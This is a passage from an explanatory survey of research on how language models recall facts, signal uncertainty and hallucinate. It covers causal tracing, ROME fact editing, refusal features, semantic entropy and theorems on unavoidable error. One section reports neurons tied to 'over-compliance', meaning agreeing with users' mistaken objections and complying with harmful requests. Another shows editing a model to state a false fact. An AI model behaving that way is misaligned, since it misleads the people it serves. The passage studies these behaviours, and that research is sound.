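| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.305 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.520 | 0.37 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.669 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.711 | 0.09 |
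| Doubao 1.6 Thinking | 3,713 | 1.217 | 0.41 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 3.447 | 0.38 |

### What a written working adds

A reasoning model can write an outline before it starts its answer. The outline becomes part of the context, so the model can look up what the third chapter should contain the same way it looks up a name. It no longer has to rely on a plan held only in its activations. The experiments above have traced such plans over about a line of verse. The model can also compare a draft with the request and write a corrected version before the user sees anything, even though the loop can't revise text it has already produced.

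The reasoning version of GPT-5 did best in the table, writing stories seven times as long as GPT-4o's with the same average number of contradictions per story. GPT-5 is also newer and generally stronger, so reasoning may explain only part of the improvement. Doubao 1.6 Thinking also reasons before it answers, but its contradiction rate was higher than GPT-4o's. An outline doesn't guarantee consistency either. DOME, a writing system that builds and updates an outline as it writes, produced 1.033 contradictions per 10,000 words.

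### Where long answers break down

In one of the stories, a patient is called Michael Johnson in his hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identity card. Li and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to find such cases. It extracted passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted the evidence for each contradiction. To test it, they planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. About 88% of the errors it reported were real, but it found only 55% of the planted ones. If it was as accurate on the main set of stories, the true number of contradictions would be about 1.6 times the number in the table. Two professional web novelists did considerably worse than o4-mini on the same test.

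The most common errors were in factual detail and timeline. When a story contradicted an earlier date or time, the original fact appeared on average 23% of the way through and the contradiction at 49%. For geography, the two passages were on average 31% of the story apart, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. A story of that length fits easily into the context of current models, so the model still had access to the earlier passage but failed to use it.

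A model's uncertainty gives some warning of contradictions. In two Qwen3 models, the next-token probabilities were 12% and 19% more spread out in contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. Li and colleagues suggest using this as a signal to stop and check.

The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to story length. *ConWriter* (2026), which tests a method for keeping stories consistent, notes that a longer story can still have fewer contradictions per 10,000 words if the added text is coherent. It also reports that strong current models still become inconsistent in long-form writing.

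Long outputs can also get stuck in the loops described in the previous section. The best models rarely change tone, style or narrative perspective by mistake. GPT-5 made 0.003 such errors per 10,000 words, compared with 0.061 errors of factual detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.004 and 0.224, respectively.

### Form and content

These figures suggest that a model can keep the style of a text consistent even when its facts are not. Across all the models, stories with more style errors were hardly more likely to have other kinds of errors, and Li and colleagues conclude that style errors have different causes from the rest.

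Dong and colleagues found a similar division in training when they compared the chat models with the base models behind them. Probes could already predict the content of an answer, such as the animal in a story, from the base models' activations. Probes for its structure, meaning its length and number of steps, were much weaker on the base models and worked well only after fine-tuning. In both kinds of model, probes could also predict better than chance whether a multiple-choice answer would be correct. The study supports the view that post-training teaches a model more about the structure of its answers than about their content.

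The model can lay out a biography of an obscure scientist as neatly as one of Einstein, because both follow the same layout. The title of the scientist's dissertation, however, has to come from what the model learned about that person.

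## How a model recalls a fact, and how it tells whether it knows one

GPT-2 completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The answer isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it from the context as it copies a name, and must get it from its parameters. Researchers study how the answer gets from the parameters to the output by altering the model's activations partway through the computation and measuring the effect on the answer.

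### Following one fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL, a version with 48 layers, on each prompt three times. In the first run they saved all the activations. In the second they added random noise to the vectors for the subject, here "Space Needle", which made the model likely to give a wrong answer. In the third they added the noise again but put back one saved activation, at a single token and layer. The effect of that activation is the probability it restores:

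effect = P(right answer, noise with one activation restored) − P(right answer, noise only)

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this came from the middle feed-forward layers. Restoring their outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. So the model has already retrieved much of what it needs by the end of "Space Needle", before it processes the words that show the sentence is about a city.

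In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the order of the steps. They used about 1,200 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Early layers first build a description of the subject at the last token of its name. To read this description, the researchers multiplied the vector there by the matrix that normally produces next-token scores, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the listed tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the output of ten early feed-forward layers reduced that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

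The words that specify the request, such as "is located in the city of", then pass their information to the last position in the prompt, and attention heads in the upper layers use that information to pick one attribute out of the description. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject in these layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect a few layers earlier. On average, the right answer ranked about 1,000th in the description before attention moved it to first place, so the heads do more than pass on the top-ranked item.

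A model can also use one recalled fact to find another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

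### The dispute over where facts are stored

If middle feed-forward layers store facts, changing one of those layers should change a fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME. It treats the second matrix in a feed-forward layer, W, as a lookup table in which a key vector k for "Space Needle" retrieves a value vector. ROME finds a value v that would make the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix to

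Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v, so the key for the Space Needle now retrieves Paris. The matrix C summarises the keys from Wikipedia text and limits how much the edit changes other facts. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time.

This is weaker evidence than it first seemed that Meng and colleagues had found where facts are kept. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the results of the two experiments for each of 652 facts in GPT-J and found almost no connection. ROME worked nearly as well at every layer tested except the last, including layers far from where the noise experiment placed the fact, so an edit can evidently override a fact without touching the place it normally comes from. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the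 variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the results of the noise experiment raised this only to 94.8%.

Some facts may be stored in the attention layers. Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own parameters linked the subject to the answer in 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and in 39% of such cases in GPT-J. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found that early feed-forward layers mattered most for recall in GPT and Llama models, but early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen. However, the effect of Qwen's early attention layers showed clearly only when they set the output of several layers to zero. Replacing the output with its noisy version made little difference.

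The sequence of steps is therefore better established than where any one fact is stored. Restoring an activation shows that information about Seattle passes through it, but not which parameters the information came from. None of these studies examined GPT-4.

### A default refusal, and what switches it off

These steps don't make a model stop when it has no fact to retrieve, because some attribute always has the highest score. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, it wrote "Pickleball". The model had no information about the name, but sentences like this usually end with a sport.

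When Lindsey and colleagues put the same question to the model as a chat, it apologised and wrote that it could find no record of such a sports figure. Features for sports still pushed it towards naming a sport, but a second group, which they labelled "can't answer" features, pushed harder towards an apology. This group is activated by features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so refusal appears to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default when a name appears, add to the effect.

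The model answers a question about Michael Jordan because its features for him activate features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

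This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. They kept the model from refusing, and a famous paper in Karpathy's field was then a reasonable guess. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Joshua Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features, it made up an answer.

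These interventions show that the features can control whether the model answers, but they don't show that the circuit is complete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

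### The same check in open models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every one wrong. Some features were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones, and the best features made this distinction in all four categories. In the smaller Gemma model, one of the features for unknown subjects responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the non-existent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

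They then asked the chat version of that model 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100%, and removing it from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-subject feature lowered the refusal rate slightly, and in one example the model invented facts about a non-existent player it had previously refused to discuss. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama.

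This check acts directly on recall. The Gemma models have attention heads that extract attributes, much like those in GPT-2, and these heads attend less to unknown subjects. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature reduced their attention even to a known subject. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, while the refusals come from the chat model, so post-training seems to have linked existing features to refusal.

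### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for signs of a false answer in single neurons, the units inside a feed-forward layer. They collected 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it answered wrongly in all ten without ever declining to answer. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. Then they trained a classifier to recognise false answers from these measurements, with a penalty that forced it to ignore nearly all the neurons.

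The classifiers needed fewer than one in a thousand of the neurons in each of six open models, which had 4 to 70 billion parameters. On new trivia answers, half of them false, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. The original classifiers also worked on the corresponding base models, so the pattern existed before post-training.

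Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, agree with a user's mistaken objection, and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the response is untrue or unsafe.

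*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines this work, and its results support the detection finding but weaken the other findings. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were highly correlated with neurons the method had not selected. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that only partly overlapped. The classifier seems to select a few neurons from large groups that carry much the same information.

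Switching off the selected neurons changed accuracy little. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma 4B, a medical version, fell from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions. Switching off random neurons in the same layers of Gemma gave 48.2%, so the selected neurons may account for only about one point of its drop. The drop also fits poorly with the name "hallucination neurons", since removing the cause of false answers ought to raise accuracy. One possible explanation is that the scoring counted refusals as wrong, so a model that became more cautious would have scored lower.

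### Asking a model to rate its own answer

A model's output also carries information about its errors. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters answer questions, then showed them each question with their answer and asked whether the answer was true. The probability a model gives to "True", written P(True), is its estimate of the chance that its answer is right.

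With a few worked examples in the prompt, these ratings were well calibrated, meaning that answers rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. Larger models rated themselves better, and showing a model several of its other attempts before asking about one of them also helped. Calibration was worse without worked examples, and the models tended to find their own answers too plausible. Most of this work used base models. A later section covers how RLHF affects calibration.

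Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before trying a question, the probability that they could answer it. This estimate, called P(IK) for "I know", rose when the prompt included a text containing the answer. To check whether a high estimate meant only that a question was easy in general, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that a small part of the estimate is specific to the model.

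### Probes for truth

A probe can take the same kind of estimate directly from the activations. Researchers label a model's answers right or wrong and train the probe to predict the label from the vector h at one position:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b but leaves the language model unchanged. Papers usually report results as AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score that always ranks wrong answers as more doubtful gives 1.

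Even a single feature can do this to some extent. Ferrando and colleagues found one in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model. It predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732 before the model had written anything. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". A later section describes a probe that predicts whether a model will withdraw its answer.

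### Semantic entropy

Asking the same question several times gives another measure of uncertainty, which requires no labelled answers. A model that has learned a fact will tend to repeat it, while a model that is guessing will tend to give different answers. The difficulty is that a correct answer can also vary in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning, using a language model to judge whether each of two answers implies the other. The simplest version of their measure, which they used for GPT-4, is

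H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the sampled answers in group c. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the Eiffel Tower five times, in an example adapted from Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?*. It writes "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower", "in France's capital, Paris", "Paris" and "It's in Rome". Four answers fall into one group and the fifth forms its own, so H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. An entropy based on exact wording would be 1.61, the maximum for five answers, because no two of them match.

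| Five sampled answers | Size of each group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All say Paris | 5 | 0 |
| Four say Paris, one says Rome | 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| Five different dissertation titles | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |
| The same false title five times | 5 | 0 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of open models and question sets, sampling ten answers per question. The method's average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the wording, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a trained probe.

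They also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who, much like the computer scientist in the invented exchange, had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims, turned each claim into questions, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

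### Where the signals fail

Probes often get worse on questions unlike those they were trained on. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested lost accuracy when they trained it on one set of questions and applied it to another. After training on trivia, P(IK) could still partly separate the mathematics and coding problems a model would solve from those it would fail, but its probabilities were unreliable. In Gao and colleagues' study, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43% of the time on questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". A classifier using random neurons was right 51% of the time. The classifier for the larger Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, reached 97%. A probe may learn what errors look like in one set of questions without learning anything more general about truth.

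Semantic entropy has a different weakness, shown in the last row of the table. A model that has learned a common misconception can give the same false answer every time, and its entropy will then be zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only confabulations, meaning false answers that change from one attempt to the next. The method can also mark a correct answer as doubtful. It did so when Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, because it grouped these as different answers.

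In other cases too, a model's internal certainty can be high when its answer is false. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various subjects, it leaned towards "Yes" even for ones it didn't know. Similarly, the known-answer features behind Claude's reply about Karpathy were active even though the model did not have the answer.

Models sometimes give false answers even when they have the relevant knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave recent GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. In a simple version, the choice is between Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model can answer "Einstein" because the theory and the name occur together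 so often. Without web search, the models chose wrongly on 2.5% to 37% of 2,925 questions. In many of these cases, the same model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately, so a check for missing knowledge would not have caught the error.

### Does a model "not know what it does not know"?

Claude 3.5 Haiku treats Batkin and Jordan differently, and researchers can reverse the difference by changing a few features, so the model must have some information about the limits of its knowledge. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher quoted by Scientific American, says "There is no difference to a language model" between true and false statements. That is right about the pretraining loss but too strong as a description of the trained network. The idea behind calling ChatGPT's output "bullshit", that nothing inside the model tracks truth, is also too strong.

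The familiarity features respond to names, semantic entropy measures agreement between answers, and a probe measures resemblance to earlier errors, so none of these signals measures truth itself. An AUROC of 0.79 means that, given one right answer and one wrong one, the method rates the right one as more doubtful about one time in five. The best evidence from inside the network comes from small open models and from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, so it is less certain how well the newest models can tell whether they know a fact.

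The phrase is often wrong for a name the model has never encountered, because the model can detect that the name is unfamiliar and decline to answer. It is closer to the truth for a half-familiar name, because the model recognizes the name but nothing reliably checks the fact. Even then, the model's probabilities may show that it is uncertain. The three different titles that a chatbot gave for Adam Kalai's dissertation have a semantic entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three answers, but someone who asked only once would have seen one confident title.

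## Why training on true text still produces false statements

A language model that learns from false statements will repeat some of them. But OpenAI argued in a September 2025 preprint that pretraining would lead a model to write falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

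A model trained on true text could avoid errors by repeating random passages from its training data, or by answering everything with "I don't know". But pretraining rewards prediction, and either strategy would make the model poor at predicting new text. The argument therefore has to show that a model which predicts text well will also make false statements. It does this by comparing writing a true statement with recognising one.

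### The "Is it valid?" task

Each text in a large set of plausible texts is either valid or an error. "I don't know" counts as valid. A text with several claims is an error if any of them is false, which is a strict standard for long answers. A biography with ten details, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, has about a 65% chance of being an error.

A classifier has to label each text from this set as valid or as an error. Half of its test examples come from the true training text, and the other half are errors drawn at random, each equally likely.

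Any language model can classify texts as valid or invalid without being trained to do so. The rule is to label a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise.

Suppose the model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 possible dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is just below that, so the classifier labels them all invalid. The only date it mislabels is the true one, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%, the same as random guessing.

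### From misclassification to false statements

The main theorem connects this rate to the model's own writing:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the misclassification rate in the "Is it valid?" task, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from looking at the two ways to misclassify a text. One is to label an error valid. Each error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the classifier labels it valid only if the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|. So the model writes these misclassified errors more than twice as often as they appear in the test.

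The other mistake is to label a true text invalid. Suppose this happens to 30% of real text. Real text is half of the test, so these mistakes make up 15% of it. If the model's probabilities match real text overall, at least 30% of its own output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be false, which is again about twice the 15% that was misclassified.

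The term |V|/|E| is the allowance for valid texts below the threshold. It is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with dates and titles, but large for yes-or-no questions, which need a separate theorem. In the birthday example, if we exclude "I don't know" as an answer, |V|/|E| is 1/364 and δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 99.73%, which is almost exactly the error rate of a model that guesses uniformly among 365 dates.

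The model gives some texts a probability above the threshold. δ is the difference between the total probability it gives these texts and their share of real text. If they make up 70% of real text but the model gives them only 60%, then multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, and shrinking the others to compensate, would lower the cross-entropy loss. δ equals the slope of the loss as that multiplier changes. The slope is zero at a minimum of the loss, so pretraining should make δ small in any model flexible enough to adjust its probabilities in this way.

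This requirement is weak, since even a model that gives every text the same probability meets it. A model that always writes "I don't know" fails it if real text usually gives a date at that point. Its δ is then close to 1 and the bound is negative, which is consistent with the fact that it makes no errors.

### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are an example of what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, picked at random, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, then in the proof we can treat the date as picked after training. The model's probabilities then have no connection to the right answer, and the expected misclassification rate for that person is 50%. Doubling this gives an error rate of 100% on such questions, so the model's overall error rate is about as high as the chance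 that the next question concerns a fact missing from the training data.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate such a chance from the sample itself. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that she has seen only once. The chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. The singleton rate, sr, applies this to training data. It is the share of training examples that answer a question which no other example answers. With N examples, the bound is

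err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know", and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term allows for an unrepresentative sample. The constants are the same in the preprint and in *Nature*.

If 20% of 100 million examples are singletons, each birthday has 364 wrong dates, and δ is zero, then the second term is 0.55 percentage points and the third is 1.46. Subtracting both from 20% leaves a minimum error rate of 18.0%.

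| Training examples | Allowance for the sample | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

Below about 330,000 examples, the bound is negative and gives no information because the proof is too loose to cover small samples. A negative bound doesn't imply that a model trained on little data is more accurate.

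For large samples, the minimum error rate can be raised very little. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest. With 100 million examples, it errs at most 20.1% of the time. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of the result, without prompts or abstention, and had already shown that a much higher minimum was impossible.

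Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The percentage in their theorem is a share of training examples, not of people. If 20 people's birthdays appear once each and 80 people's appear ten times each, the birthdays that appear once make up 20 of 820 examples, or 2.4%. The error rate is also an average weighted by how often each person's birthday appears in the training data, where Einstein appears far more than a local councillor. Someone who asks only about obscure people will see many more errors.

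In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The rate of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once. When they deliberately made a model miscalibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, the rate fell by half in some cases. Both results fit the theorem, since greater miscalibration (a larger δ) lowers the minimum rate of false statements.

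### Spelling, letter counting and birthdays

The theorem relates false statements to classifiers' mistakes, which researchers understand better. Spelling is easy to classify because a few regular patterns separate "Greetings. How can I help?" from "Greatings. How kan eye help?", and they recur in nearly every text. The minimum error rate is therefore close to zero, and base models rarely misspell words.

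Counting letters also follows a rule, but some models are badly suited to learning it. When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. The model receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters. More examples of letter counting might not have helped V3 much, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells out the word in its working and correctly counts one D.

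Birthdays follow no rule that a model could learn, so a better model does no better than a worse one on a date that neither has seen. Capital cities are just as arbitrary, but they appear in the training data so often that the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear exactly once) is near zero, so models seldom get them wrong.

The singleton account doesn't easily explain invented book and article references, a well-known type of hallucination. Publications tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is closer to that of letter-counting errors, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The same may be true of dissertation titles, which a model can get wrong even when they appear on several web pages.

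### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users' questions resemble those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where these assumptions fail. The theorem doesn't give an error rate for GPT-4 or any other model. Outsiders can't calculate GPT-4's singleton rate because OpenAI has not released the training data.

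Calibration is the theorem's most important assumption for chatbots. Pretraining encourages calibration, but post-training has other aims and can change it. The theorem therefore applies to base models, and OpenAI states that hallucinations are inevitable only for them. OpenAI's counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never states a falsehood, and it is badly calibrated as a model of language. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, said in a December 2025 talk that post-training could in principle eliminate false statements. In practice it doesn't, partly because most benchmarks reward guessing, as the next section explains.

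Adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough to prevent false statements, because the theorem already accounts for such text. A base model learns how often people admit ignorance, which has little to do with what the model itself has failed to learn.

Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent false statements either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that a model that assigns any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, assign some to false ones. More data alone doesn't prevent this. The result assumes, as Kalai and Vempala originally did, that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The framework also defines true statements as those the source contains, so a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it writes something that isn't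 in Wikipedia, even if it is correct.

The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true works for birthdays but not for science. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that it would make discovery practically impossible, because every discovery is an unseen truth. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If each frontier statement has a 50% chance of being true, a model that guesses among them will make, on average, one discovery for every falsehood. When they trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, the models whose training data had more facts seen only once made more discoveries. The guessing that leads a model to state false birthdays can therefore be useful in fields where facts follow patterns.

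### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a better-known proof of a stronger conclusion, using a different method. It defines hallucination as any failure to reproduce the output of a "ground truth" function, which assigns one correct answer to every question. The proof uses a diagonal argument, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

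Suppose we number all the models in some family, at every stage of their training, and number all possible questions too. We then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question also has to differ from every earlier model's answer to it, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. More training doesn't help, because the list already includes every stage of training.

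The logic is sound, but the proof defines the correct answers so that the models must get some wrong, so it gives no reason to expect mistakes about a birthday or a dissertation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover errors on problems a model has the computing power to solve. They also exempt models that never answer and models that get facts from a search engine or database.

A model can give false answers to infinitely many questions and still rarely give one in practice, as Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. If users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on, the infinitely many questions after the twentieth together come up about once in a million times, and hardly anyone would notice if a model failed on all of them. So it doesn't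 follow from the infinity of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes after repeating the diagonal argument.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the probability of an error as small as one likes, even when the diagonal argument applies. The learner in their proof just memorises answers to short questions and, they concede, may need an enormous amount of data, so the result doesn't offer a practical way to prevent errors. It does show that real errors come from the data or the algorithm. This fits well with the singleton account, in which errors occur because facts are missing from the data.

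OpenAI's public summary of its paper lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, on the grounds that models can abstain when uncertain. This contradicts the title of Xu and colleagues' paper, "Hallucination is Inevitable," more than its content. Xu and colleagues consider a general problem solver that must eventually answer questions outside its training data, while OpenAI's counterexample answers a fixed set of questions and declines the rest. Both groups agree that some problems are too hard for any model to compute, but OpenAI considers "I don't know" a valid response to those as well.

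### Limited memory

The memory-limit theorem is a more serious challenge to the idea that abstention solves the problem. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) considers a world in which every claim missing from the training data counts as false. A model could be perfect by accepting the claims it has seen and rejecting all others, but its parameters don't have enough space to store them all. Random facts compete for that space with grammar and reasoning, which do more to lower the loss.

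In their model, training rewards a high confidence for facts and a low one for false claims, using the logarithmic loss. One might expect a model that is short of memory to forget some facts, or to become unsure about all of them. Guo and Li prove that when facts are a tiny, random fraction of all plausible claims, the best strategy is different. The model gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most false claims a confidence of zero, but gives a share q of them exactly the same confidence as the facts. The memory available for each fact determines q:

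bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

If a model stores 10 bits per fact, about one false claim in 1,000 is indistinguishable from a fact. With 5 bits, the share rises to one in 32, or roughly 11 of the 364 wrong dates for a person's birthday.

A simple storage scheme shows where the formula comes from. The scheme stores a 5-bit code computed from each person's birthday, instead of the birthday itself, and accepts any date whose code matches. The true date always passes, but because there are only 32 possible codes, about one wrong date in 32 also passes, and the stored data contains nothing to show that it is wrong.

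Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. As the theorem predicts, the models gave some strings they had never seen confidences as high as those of the real ones. Guo and Li then fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 book identification numbers or random numbers of the same length. The results came within 14% to 22% of the theoretical limit. Putting more weight on recalling every fact during training also made the small models accept many more false ones.

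The advice to abstain when uncertain doesn't help with the false claims that the model accepts, because the model isn't uncertain about them. Raising the confidence threshold enough to remove them would also remove the facts. With the same memory, a different strategy can accept fewer false claims, but only by rejecting more true ones.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Guo and Li's theorem applies to a model that relies only on its parameters. OpenAI's error-free program stores its answers in a database, so the memory limit does not apply to it, and Guo and Li also expect outside sources to help. Their theorem concerns judging whole claims, not writing them, and nobody knows how many bits a model like GPT-4 uses to store each obscure fact.

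### False statements in the training text

The most familiar explanation, which the accounts so far leave out, is that models repeat mistakes in their training data. OpenAI includes this among the causes as "garbage in, garbage out". The theorems assume error-free data to show that cleaning the data would not be enough to prevent false statements, and the errors in real data should lead to more of them.

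Unlike invented birthdays, some false answers come directly from the training text. A popular misconception, such as the claim that London is the biggest city in Europe, may appear thousands of times, so the model can learn it as firmly as a fact. Repetition makes a model less likely to invent an answer, but here it makes the false answer more likely. People can often recognise and correct a common misconception, though they couldn't correct millions of obscure birthdays one by one. OpenAI reports that post-training reduces some common misconceptions, including conspiracy theories.

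### Errors about facts the model knows

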